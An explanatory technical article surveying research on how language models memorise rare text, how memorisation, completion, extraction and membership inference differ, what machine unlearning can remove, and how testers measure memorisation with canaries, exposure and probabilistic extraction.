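# How language models memorise rare text sequences, and what can be extracted after unlearning

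## Token sequences, n-grams and what unlearning promises

A language model is a program that predicts text. It is trained on a very large body of writing, and most of what it learns is general, such as grammar, common facts and the usual structure of a letter or a computer program. But given the right opening words, many models also reproduce passages from their training data word for word, occasionally including passages that appeared there only a few times. Machine unlearning refers to attempts to remove such material from a model after training. Judging whether an attempt has worked requires a little of the arithmetic behind prediction and some care with terms that researchers have used loosely.

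### Tokens and the probability of a string

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. At each step, it uses the tokens so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm runs the model over real text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms, the loss for a single token is 0.105 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, and 0.693 if it gave it 0.5.

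The probability of a whole string is a product. For a prompt p and a continuation of ℓ tokens y₁ to y_ℓ, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, write it as

q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(y_ℓ | p, y₁ … y_ℓ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Take a string of seven tokens. If the model gives each of them 0.9, the string has probability 0.9⁷, about 0.48. If it gives each of them 0.5, the result is 0.5⁷, about 0.008, or once in 128. Length makes the gap much worse: over fifty tokens the same two rates give about 0.005 and about 10⁻¹⁵.

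A decoding rule turns these probabilities into output. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, often only from the leading candidates. The two rules can give very different chances of producing the same string. If each of the seven tokens is the most probable at its step, greedy decoding outputs the string every time, even at 0.5 per token, while sampling produces it on average once in 128 tries. If six of the tokens have probability 0.9 and the seventh has 0.4, behind a rival at 0.5, the string's probability rises to about 0.21, but greedy decoding will never produce it. With sampling, a string of probability p turns up at least once in n tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a string with a probability of 1 in 128 needs about 380 tries for a 95% chance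 of appearing.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. A string of seven tokens is one 7-gram and contains five overlapping 3-grams. Researchers use n-grams mainly to decide whether two texts count as the same, for instance by treating a string as part of the training data if it shares at least one n-gram with some training document. To test a model on a string, they usually split the string in two, prompt the model with the first part (the prefix), and check whether it continues with the second (the suffix).

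### Two senses of "rare"

A string can be rare in the sense that the training data contain few copies of it, or in the sense that ordinary knowledge of language gives almost no help in predicting it. Many strings are rare in only one of these senses. A numbered list that runs "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3" may occur once on the whole web, yet any reader can continue it. The text of a popular software licence would be hopeless to guess from scratch, but the training data contain thousands of copies.

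Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, built a classification on this difference. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, and looked at strings where a model given the first 32 tokens reproduces the next 32 exactly. They call a string recited if it has at least six duplicates in the data. Strings that follow a simple repeating or counting pattern are reconstructed, and a model can produce those perfectly without having seen them. The rest are recollected. These have few copies, but some still follow a pattern, because the rules catch only two kinds, and the recollected computer code turned out to be largely templates of other kinds. The case for unlearning is clearest for a string that has few copies and can't be predicted from a pattern, such as a private telephone number that someone posted once, because a model that reliably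 produces it almost certainly learned it from that post.

### Memorised, completed, extracted, detected

Memorisation is a claim about cause. A model has memorised a training sequence if it gives that sequence a higher probability than it would have given without training on it. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of the subject, state the general version, which goes back to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. For a training procedure A, a dataset S and an example i,

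mem(A, S, i) = (average performance on i after training on S) − (average performance on i after training on S without i)

The averages are over the randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. For text, "performance" can be the probability the model assigns to the sequence.

Completion means that the model continues a prefix with the expected suffix, whether or not the text was in the training data. Extraction means getting the model to output a training sequence that it has memorised. Membership inference means deciding, from the model's behaviour, whether a given text was in the training data.

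An invented sentence shows how these can differ. Suppose "Orla Venn was born on 9 March" occurs once in a model's training data and each word is one token. The prefix is "Orla Venn was born on" and the suffix is "9 March". The table gives three made-up outcomes.

| Case | Probability of "9 March" without training on the sentence | Probability after training on it | Model's top date after training | Result |
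|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.003 | 0.95 | 9 March | Memorised, completed and extractable; detectable by comparison |
| B | 0.003 | 0.03 | 1 January | Memorised and detectable by comparison, but not completed under greedy decoding |
| C | 0.06 | 0.06 | 9 March | Completed, but not memorised; the model gives nothing away about membership |

In case B, sampling would eventually produce "9 March", but among dozens of other dates and with nothing to mark it as the true one. An observer can detect the tenfold rise only with some estimate of the first figure. Without one, nobody can tell that 0.03 is a rise, so nobody can infer the sentence's membership even though the model has memorised it. In case C, an observer may still guess correctly that the sentence was in the data, by luck or because it comes from a website that everyone trains on, but the guess uses no information from the model.

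Extraction requires that the sequence was in the training data, as Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Membership in that data, however, does not guarantee that anyone can extract the text.

All of this happens in real models. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab found an example of Case C. They gave Pythia 6.9B a line of medical abbreviations ending in "SGOT:", and the model continued with "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and the next entry of the list. This continuation occurs exactly once in the training data, but an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training reached that text, produced it too. The model had already learnt enough medical vocabulary to fill in the list, so it did not need to memorise the sequence from that one exposure.

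Cooper and Swanberg's group tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. With 10-token suffixes, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the earlier passages and 1.84% of the later ones. The second figure is the false-positive rate, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was due to predictable text rather than memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, the figures fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. Short matches are therefore weak evidence of memorisation, and a seven-token match is shorter than either length tested here.

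The same experiments bear on a disagreement over what "extractable" means. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) call a sequence extractable if the model completes it and someone can prove that it was in the training data. The medical list counts as extracted under that definition. Cooper and colleagues also require the model to give the sequence a higher probability than it gives comparable text outside the training data. Their definition is safer because it excludes sequences the model would have produced even without training on them.

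A model can memorise most of a book in a form that is impractical to extract. For Llama 3.1 70B and *The Da Vinci Code*, passages covering 68.5% of the text showed evidence of memorisation, using a more recent novel by the same author as the comparison. Passages that an attacker could expect to obtain verbatim within 100,000 queries covered 12.3%. Some of the rest were so improbable that sampling them would take longer than the age of the universe.

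Membership inference can also succeed where extraction fails. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) attacked a model of 140 million parameters using 128 shadow models, which they trained on different random halves of the data to learn how each text changes a model's behaviour. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely members, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from blind guessing. None was practically extractable. Even the easiest had only about a one in 100,000 chance of appearing per attempt, so it would have taken some 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting it once. The model is small by present standards and the attack took a lot of computing, so the result is weak evidence of how often an outsider could do this to a commercial system.

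### Why someone wants a string removed

Personal data was the first motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets people demand that companies erase data about them. Machine learning researchers often read the article as also covering models trained on that data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that lawyers still dispute this reading. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, adopted an opinion on AI models. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could identify the people behind the training data or extract their personal data from the model, according to a notice from Luxembourg's authority (CNPD, *EDPB opinion on AI models*, 2024). If a developer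 has processed data unlawfully, regulators might order it to erase some or all of the dataset or to retrain the model, according to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* by the law firm CMS.

GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced on request. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the memorised lyrics inside the model were themselves a reproduction under copyright law, separate from the lyrics in its answers. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop both kinds of reproduction, and that the judges inferred memorisation by comparing the original lyrics with the output from simple prompts, without knowing the training data. That inference is sound for long lyrics but would be poor for a line of seven tokens. The case is pending at the Higher Regional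 Court in Munich, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. In July 2026 GEMA also won damages from the music generator Suno (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). Conventus Law describes that judgment as extending the same reasoning from lyrics to six musical compositions.

Faulty data are probably a common problem. A model memorises unusual examples whether they are right or wrong, and Usynin and colleagues explain that during training a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable from a valuable example of something uncommon. A developer who later finds the error would want to remove its effect on the model. Developers may also want to remove dangerous material, such as a paper on designing viruses, but the target is then usually a body of knowledge that no single string contains.

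### Exact and inexact unlearning

Unlearning starts by dividing the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples to be unlearned, and a retain set, which holds the rest. Exact unlearning means training a new model from scratch on the retain set. Some schemes provide the same guarantee with less computation by training separate models on separate portions of the data, so that only one needs retraining. Inexact unlearning keeps the trained model and alters its parameters to make it resemble a retrained one, usually without a proof that it does.

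The reason for accepting the weaker version is the cost of retraining. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost over $100 million, and nobody will spend that each time a person asks to have one sentence removed. They say an unlearning method should cost less than retraining and produce a model that is similar to the retrained one and performs about as well on new data as the original did.

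Retraining is the usual standard of comparison because a text that the training procedure never processed cannot have shaped the parameters. The second term in the formula for memorisation describes a model that was not trained on the text, and retraining builds that model. Researchers compare the retrained and unlearned models by their behaviour rather than their parameters, because two networks can compute the same function with quite different parameters, and even two training runs on the same data end with different parameters if their random starting points differ. They often do this through a game. A referee flips a coin to decide whether to give an observer an example from the forget set or one that the model never trained on. The observer also receives the unlearned model and guesses which kind of example it is. If unlearning has worked as well as retraining, even the best observer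 will be right only half the time.

A model retrained from scratch without a sequence can sometimes still complete it. Liu and colleagues trained models, collected 50-token sequences whose second half the models completed exactly, deleted those sequences from the data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of them. When the filter also removed passages that partly overlapped with the sequences, the figure dropped to about 1%. Near-copies elsewhere in the data explained many of the sequences the new models could still complete, and others were simple patterns such as counting. Cooper and colleagues object that near-copies are effectively training data, so many of these completions are still memorisation. They are probably right, but a developer who deletes one copy and retrains has the same problem whether or not the completions count as memorisation.

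Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which concerns the influence of training data on the parameters, from suppression, which concerns the model's outputs. The same distinction applies to testing an unlearned model. A tester can check whether the model still produces the text (suppression) and whether anyone can tell that the developer once trained on it (removal).

The answers can differ in either direction. Suppose the developer of the model in case A unlearns Orla Venn's birthday by pushing the probability of "9 March" down to 0.00001. The model no longer produces the date. But a model never trained on the sentence would give that date a probability of 0.003, like most other days of the year. An observer who notices that this one day has become nearly impossible learns that the sentence was in the data and, very likely, when her birthday is. In case C, a freshly retrained model will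 still answer "9 March", and nobody could tell from its answer whether the sentence had ever been in the data.

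## How a model comes to memorise a rare sequence

In the invented example, training on one sentence raised the probability of Orla Venn's birthday from 0.003 to 0.95 in case A but only to 0.03 in case B. The effect of training varies just as widely for real strings, and the number of copies in the training data explains only part of the variation. The rest depends on the model's size, when the string appears in training, the text around it, and how predictable the string is without memorisation.

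### One update, and the updates that follow

The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A token's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. If the correct token has probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to its score is −(1 − p), so a training step pushes the score up in proportion to 1 − p. This push is close to its maximum at p = 0.003 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. If the birthday is a single token and the other scores stay fixed, raising its probability from 0.003 to 0.03 takes an increase of about 2.3 in its score, while raising it from 0.003 to 0.95 takes about 8.75. Measured by score, case B (0.03) is therefore roughly a quarter of the way to case A (0.95).

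The scores depend on parameters that all strings share. For each string the training algorithm computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way. If the size of the step (the learning rate) is η, a small step on string z changes the loss on string x by about

−η ∇L(x) · ∇L(z)

where ∇L is the gradient for each string. When x and z are the same string, the product is a square, so the step lowers the string's own loss. When they differ, the product can have either sign. Training on one string may help another or undo what the model learned from it.

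Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tracked this balance through Pythia's training in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They chose 32 frequent sequences (more than five copies in the data) and 32 rare ones (five or fewer), all of which the final model reproduces, plus two control groups with similar copy counts that it does not reproduce. At saved checkpoints, they simulated a training step and scored how well its direction matched the direction that would lower the loss on each sequence, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no effect. In the one-billion-parameter model, the frequent sequences scored 0.3 to 0.4 on their own updates, the rare ones about 0.25 and the controls about 0.18.

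Updates from other training data interfered increasingly with the frequent sequences as training went on, but on average had no effect on the rare ones. Eichin and colleagues infer that frequent sequences must be repeated to counter this constant interference, while the rare ones that survive rely on parameters that later training doesn't disturb. But the control sequences also escaped interference, so this can't fully explain why a model memorises a rare sequence. The rare sequence's stronger response to its own updates is the better candidate. The samples are small, and the simulated steps leave out the optimiser's momentum, the part of each real step that carries over from earlier ones.

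### Copies, corpus size and model size

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) tested whether a model can memorise a sequence from a single appearance in training. The researchers took partly trained Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, added a new 256-token sequence to the next batch, and continued training for 200 steps. A batch is the group of sequences whose gradients are averaged for one training step, so each sequence counts for less in a larger batch. With batches of 128, the larger model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens in a row, or about five when the researchers had shuffled the sequence's tokens. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, and the researchers concluded that models of this size are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary sequence from one appearance.

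They also examined the sequences that the larger model reproduced even though a search had found few copies in the data. Of these, 54% were templates whose variable parts the prompt usually supplied, 21% were variants of other text with different spacing, punctuation or wording, 17% followed a counting or repeating pattern, and 8% combined frequent patterns. The case against one-shot memorisation is strong for long passages but weaker for a string of seven tokens, which is shorter than the 12-token peak. However, the model could have guessed some of those 12 tokens without training on the sequence.

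For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) later trained larger models from scratch, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, choosing the number of copies of each text at random. With the smaller corpus, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the sets of test questions. Wikipedia passages had a measurably lower loss after four copies, but verbatim reproduction began to rise only at sixteen. Nearly all of these effects were weaker with the larger corpus at the same number of copies, so memorisation depends on how common a string is relative to the rest of the training data. The 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies to memorise a text than the smaller one.

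Size has a similar effect in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned the open Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the same data. The share of sequences memorised grew in proportion to the number of parameters raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, depending on the model and data. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore multiplied the share by about 2.5 to 7. The largest model also memorised 93% to 95% of the sequences that the smallest did. Capability gained through longer training matters too. When Huang and colleagues compared checkpoints of one model, those from later in training memorised longer stretches of the inserted text.

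### Strings the model can half predict

The shuffled sequences were harder to memorise because the model began further from the right answer. To study this effect, Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned models for one pass over a million sequences of 128 tokens. They then checked which 50-token continuations the models reproduced, leaving out any that the original model could already complete. In their main analysis they also removed near-duplicates. Before the fine-tuning, they had taken one gradient step on each sequence separately, recorded how far its loss fell, and undone the step. Using this and a few similar measurements, a classifier given one sequence that would be memorised and one that would not could usually identify the memorised one at least 90% of the time. Few sequences were memorised. In the Pythia runs, the share ranged from 0.015% of general web text to 4.6% of emails.

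Sequences tended to respond faster to the trial step if their 8-grams were common in the pretraining data, the large general corpus used to train the original model. Among sequences that responded equally fast, those that the model went on to memorise usually shared many more 8-grams with the rest of the fine-tuning data. In one group of mathematical web pages, the median number of matches was 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for the others. A passage that occurs once can be made of pieces that occur thousands of times, and counting exact copies does not reveal this. This correlation was reversed for Pythia and the emails until the researchers counted 32-grams instead of 8-grams.

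### What the surrounding context supplies

Sometimes a predictable string is harder to memorise. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on pairs of an input and a desired response. The loss masks the input, so the model reads it but learns to predict only the response. Their canaries included bank customers' queries with an invented name and a four-digit reference code. The response always contained the code, while the input either showed it too or had "[redacted]" in its place.

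The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on 10,003 examples, some of which they replaced with copies of 64 canaries. To test for memorisation, they hid the code in the input and ranked the true code among all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave it. They report the result as exposure, which is 13.29 when the true code ranks first and about 1 when it ranks in the middle. When the code was also redacted from the training inputs, median exposure was 3.95 after four appearances (a rank of about 650), 8.90 after eight (about 21) and 13.29 after sixteen. When the code was visible during training, median exposure was only 1.18 after 64 appearances (about 4,400). A model never trained on the canaries scored 0.98.

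The models trained on visible codes had learned to copy. When the input contained a different code, GPT-OSS-20B repeated the new code every time. It probably memorised so little because copying brings the code's probability, p, close to 1. This leaves 1 − p close to zero, so the update does little to connect the code with the customer's name. When the input gave the code in a disguised form, such as binary digits, exposure generally fell between the two extremes.

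This is consistent with the results on half-predictable strings, because general knowledge of language is in the parameters and still helps when someone tests the model later, whereas a code in the input helps only while it is there. A private number may leave little trace if it occurs in both the question and the answer, but may be extractable after a few copies if it occurs only in the answer. Developers can also deliberately leave selected tokens out of the loss, a method called "goldfish loss" that was used to train the open Apertus models. *Apertus* (2025) reports that models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained this way reproduced inserted book passages no better than the baseline, however often the passages had appeared.

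### Timing and neighbouring examples

Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied where the canaries appeared while keeping the number of appearances the same. The table gives median exposure for GPT-OSS-20B after eight appearances with redacted inputs. Under cosine decay, a common schedule, the learning rate shrinks as training proceeds.

| Where the eight appearances fall | Constant learning rate | Cosine decay |
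|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 (about 780th) | 8.76 (about 23rd) |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 (about 23rd) | 8.16 (about 35th) |
| Last fifth | 13.29 (1st) | 1.32 (about 4,000th) |

At a constant learning rate, canaries that appear late are memorised better because little training remains to overwrite them. In a related set of runs, sixteen appearances in the first fifth of training gave a median of only 9.29, so eight late appearances led to more memorisation than sixteen early ones. With cosine decay, the late steps were too small to teach the model much. The two schedules also had different peak learning rates, so decay may not explain the whole difference, but the same reversal occurred with matched peaks in four models that read screenshots.

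In the Hubble pretraining runs, Wei and colleagues found that models retained text better when it appeared late in training. The final model had not retained text inserted only in the first quarter, and text inserted in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread evenly throughout. Judging the risk that a rare string can be extracted therefore requires knowing the learning-rate schedule as well as the string's position in training.

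How strongly a model memorises a canary also depends on the other canaries in the training run. When all 64 canaries appeared four times each, GPT-OSS-20B's median exposure was 3.95. The median for canaries that appeared four times rose to 13.29 in runs where others appeared 16, 32 or 64 times. These mixed runs contained 1,856 canary examples, compared with 256, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the more frequent canaries from that of the total amount of canary text.

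A better-controlled experiment with Qwen3-4B changed only the order of the examples. Moving a group of 64 extra canaries from just after the measured ones to just before them raised exposure for 86% of the measured canaries, with a median gain of 4.77. Schwarzschild and colleagues don't know whether the earlier examples help or the later ones interfere. In either case, a developer who tries to find how many copies it takes for memorisation to start by putting canaries with many different copy counts into one run may get a figure that is far too low for a string with no other canaries near it.

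### Partial recall comes first

Memorisation builds up gradually, but a test for verbatim reproduction gives only a pass or a fail. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) measured the build-up in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, published in TACL. They fine-tuned eight models, from 1.4 to 70 billion parameters, for up to eight passes over at most 5,000 examples. After each pass they gave the models a prefix of 12, 16 or 20 tokens and checked whether they reproduced the next 20 tokens exactly. They also computed an n-gram score, the share of 4-, 5- and 6-grams in the true continuation that appeared anywhere in the output.

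One training pass before a model first reproduced an example exactly, that example usually already had a higher n-gram score than examples the model never memorised. Much of the memorisation happened before the models reached their best results on held-out data, so stopping training at that point, as is usual, does not prevent it. Without countermeasures, Pythia memorised 12.2% of examples at 2.8 billion parameters and 21.8% at 12 billion, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 memorised 25.7%. Stopping once the average n-gram score reached 20 cut the larger Pythia's figure to 9.8% but left task performance about 8% below its best.

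The early warning follows partly from the definitions, because a model one token short of the full text already matches most of its n-grams. It is still useful, since a test for exact matches would detect nothing at that stage. Eichin and colleagues saw a similar lag in pretraining. After 10,000 steps, less than a tenth of the way through, their billion-parameter Pythia ranked the correct token first for more than 80% of the tokens in the sequences it would eventually memorise, though it could not yet reproduce many of those sequences in full.

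### Where the memory sits

In 2024, Huang and colleagues found reason to doubt that each memorised string has its own few parameters, which a developer could find and delete. They trained two copies of a 160-million-parameter Pythia checkpoint on almost the same data, but inserted the sequences into only one copy's data. The control copy, which never trained on those sequences, still correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens the other copy had memorised.

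For the remaining tokens, the researchers transplanted activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes while reading a prompt) from the trained copy into the control. Transplants at a single layer could make the control produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transplants still worked when the control's own weights carried out that layer's computation. In another test, they replaced the activations at individual positions in the prompt, and many of the memorised tokens did not change. They concluded that the model stores partial information in many places and rebuilds the rest with its general ability to write. A few lower layers differed more between the copies and probably hold some information specific to the inserted text.

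More recent work has found that recall depends on very few components. Eichin and colleagues ranked the parameters of the billion-parameter Pythia model by how much they had lowered the loss on the memorised sequences, then set the top ones to zero. Zeroing at most one parameter in 50,000 stopped the model reproducing the sampled sequences and changed the loss on control text by less than 0.1. In models of up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head, a component that passes information between token positions, was enough to stop the recall. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) also reports that pruning redundant heads suppresses verbatim memorisation.

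The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Zeroing a component can show that recall depends on it, but not that a particular string is stored there. The zeroing removed all the sampled sequences together, and Eichin and colleagues suggest that an attention head in the first layer provides a shared mechanism for memorised text. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes a similar problem with individual neurons, where removing those linked to one sequence often affects the recall of others.

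Researchers also disagree about which layers matter. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), some studies point to the lower layers, but another reduced verbatim memorisation by switching off attention in the highest ones. The paper attributes these conflicting results to differences between forms of memorisation. Another possible reason is that starting a memorised passage and continuing it rely on partly different components. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) found that the components that start a passage can also continue it, while some others can only continue it. At present, there is stronger evidence that developers can weaken verbatim recall in general than that they can remove one string without affecting the rest.

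### Whether models need to memorise rare examples

Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that an accurate model may have to memorise some of its data. As Usynin and colleagues explain the argument, natural data have a long tail, meaning that a few kinds of example are common and a great many are rare. A rare kind may have only one example in the training set and differ so much from the common kinds that general patterns don't help. If another example of that kind appears later, the model can handle it only if it fitted the first, but a model that fits lone examples also fits lone mistakes. Experiments on large image and text datasets support part of this argument, because many training examples made a large difference to a model's performance on just a few test examples.

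Huang and colleagues object that the texts language models reproduce are neither rare nor noisy. In their sample from the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, 94% of the memorised sequences occurred at least once in every five million training examples. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) goes further, claiming that pretraining text that appears fewer than four times poses no significant privacy, security or copyright risk.

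The objection is a good reason not to use Feldman's theory to explain why models recite software licences and famous passages. But a model can memorise a sequence in Feldman's sense without reciting it, as case B showed. The theory also gives no reason to think accuracy would suffer if a developer removed one private telephone number, because its digits probably don't help to predict anything else.

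The theory suggests that seeing a string once or a few times will raise its probability, and the extraction studies suggest that the rise will seldom be enough for the model to produce the text. Schwarzschild and colleagues' results with screenshots fit both. After a single appearance with the code hidden, one model ranked the true code about 1,150th of 20,000 candidates, compared with about 9,300th for a model that had not trained on it. None of the four models could output a code exactly after one or two appearances.

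A threshold of four copies would still be unsafe for fine-tuning. In the email experiments, a model of only 1.7 billion parameters reproduced many codes after four appearances when other canaries in the same run appeared more often. The threshold is more plausible for pretraining, but only for what the model will output, because single copies in Hubble had measurable effects well before any passage could be extracted.

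## Checking whether a particular sequence is memorised

Memorisation is defined by comparing a model trained with a sequence to one trained without it, but a tester usually has only the first. Testers therefore either compare the sequence with similar strings from outside the training data or check whether the model reproduces it. The right choice depends on how long the sequence is, whether the tester can list plausible alternatives to it, and whether the aim is to learn what the model has stored or what a user could extract.

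### Ranking a string against its alternatives

A string's raw probability is poor evidence of memorisation. Any good model of English finds "Mary had a little lamb" more probable than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, solved this problem by comparing a canary only with strings built in the same way. They added a sentence such as "The random number is 281265017" to the training data, with randomly chosen digits, and trained a model. They then ranked the canary by probability among all the sentences that differed from it only in the digits. If there are R candidates,

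exposure = log₂ R − log₂ rank

The formula measures how much the model helps someone guess the number. Without the model, finding it takes about R/2 guesses on average. Working down the model's list takes as many guesses as the canary's rank. The base-2 logarithm of the first count divided by the second is log₂ R − log₂ rank − 1, and Carlini and colleagues drop the −1 for convenience.

A nine-digit number has 10⁹ candidates, so a canary at rank 1 has the maximum exposure of log₂ 10⁹, or about 29.9 bits. At rank 1,000, its exposure is 29.9 − 10.0, or about 19.9 bits, and an attacker needs 1,000 guesses instead of about 500 million. The maximum depends on the number of candidates. In the OpenAI experiments, four-digit codes with an exposure of 13.29 bits ranked first, but a nine-digit number with the same exposure would rank only about 100,000th.

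Exposure also shows how unlikely a result would be without memorisation. A random canary that was never in the training data is equally likely to have any rank in the list, so it reaches an exposure of e or more with probability about 2⁻ᵉ. Half of such canaries reach 1, and about one in a thousand reaches 10.

A canary can have rank 1 without appearing in the model's ordinary output. In one small model that predicted text character by character, 281265017 was about 15 times as probable as the next most probable number, which differed by one digit. But the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have got the first digit wrong. An attacker who can read the model's probabilities can still find the number. Carlini and colleagues wrote a search algorithm that always extends the most probable partly completed number. It found a fully memorised canary in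 about 100,000 queries, compared with the billion needed to check every candidate.

To test how exposure relates to extraction, the researchers trained models with different degrees of memorisation and ran the search on each. The search always recovered the canary when its exposure was above 33, meaning it ranked clearly first among the candidates, and never when its exposure was below 31. Both figures exceed the maximum of 29.9 because they are estimates. Ranking a billion candidates is slow, so the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the probabilities of a sample. With this method, a canary much more probable than the other candidates can get an estimated exposure above the true maximum.

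Real secrets behaved similarly. Carlini and colleagues trained separate models on the emails of several Enron employees, which became public during a federal investigation. The search recovered three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they tested. It found a social security number with an exposure of 32 but missed a credit card number with an exposure of 36. There are about 10¹⁶ possible credit card numbers, so their maximum exposure is about 53.

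Exposure's main advantage is that it can reveal memorisation long before a model outputs the string. In tests of Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, canaries made of random words reached an exposure of only about 10 after 10,000 insertions. The model assigned them roughly 1,000 times the probability of comparable phrases, yet the search could not have extracted them. But measuring exposure requires a list of equally plausible alternatives, which a tester can make for a telephone number by varying the digits, but not for a paragraph of a novel. Canaries also measure how a training run treats strings of their kind, and the results can change with their position and with the other canaries in the run.

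### Prompting with the prefix

The usual test for ordinary text is to prompt the model with the sequence's prefix and check whether greedy decoding produces the exact suffix. Researchers call this discoverable extraction. The prefix and suffix are typically 50 tokens each. The test is repeatable and takes little compute, and developers often report the result when they release a model.

Greedy decoding can also miss text that users would see. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage from the training data of Pythia 12B. The model ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens, second for the next one, and first for all the rest. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token at that one step and did not return to the passage. With sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the whole suffix had a 16.2%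 chance of appearing.

They propose measuring the chance that a suffix of probability p appears at least once in n attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester doesn't have to generate any text to do this, because a single pass over the prefix and the true suffix is enough to compute p. Reaching a chance of c takes

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

If the probability of generating the sequence on each attempt is p = 0.001, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or −2.9957 / −0.0010005, which rounds up to 2,995. When p is small, the number needed for a 95% chance is close to 3/p.

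| Probability per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 0.162 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.00001 | about 300,000 |

The calculation assumes independent attempts with the same prompt and settings. Hayes and colleagues checked it by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the results matched the predictions.

In a test on 10,000 Enron emails from Pythia's training data, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the 2.8-billion-parameter model, while sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step could eventually extract 9.04%. The remaining emails each had at least one token outside the top 40, so this form of sampling could never produce them. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the rates were 3.07% with greedy decoding and 16.07% with sampling. But the greedy rate can also overstate what a casual user would see. If an email counts as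 extracted only when there is a 99.9% chance of obtaining it, sampling from the smaller model needed about 170 attempts per email to match the greedy rate.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. Under greedy decoding, Pythia 1B reproduced more emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B, another open model trained on the same data. Under sampling, GPT-Neo reproduced more for every number of attempts. The probabilistic measure takes no more computation than the greedy one and gives more information, so it is better when the tester can read the model's token probabilities. Otherwise, the tester has to generate the text and count matches.

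### Allowing small differences

Both tests can fail because of a single space, which would hardly matter to a reader or a court. Llama 2 70B gave one passage from *The Great Gatsby* a probability of less than 0.001 in its exact form, but 0.777 when small variations were allowed, such as "money— that" for "money—that".

Adding up the probabilities of all the near-copies is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than 10¹² variants that differ from it in at most two places. A tester could instead sample many continuations and count those close enough to the original, but if the near-copies have a total probability of 0.001, a reliable estimate requires about 100,000 samples per passage.

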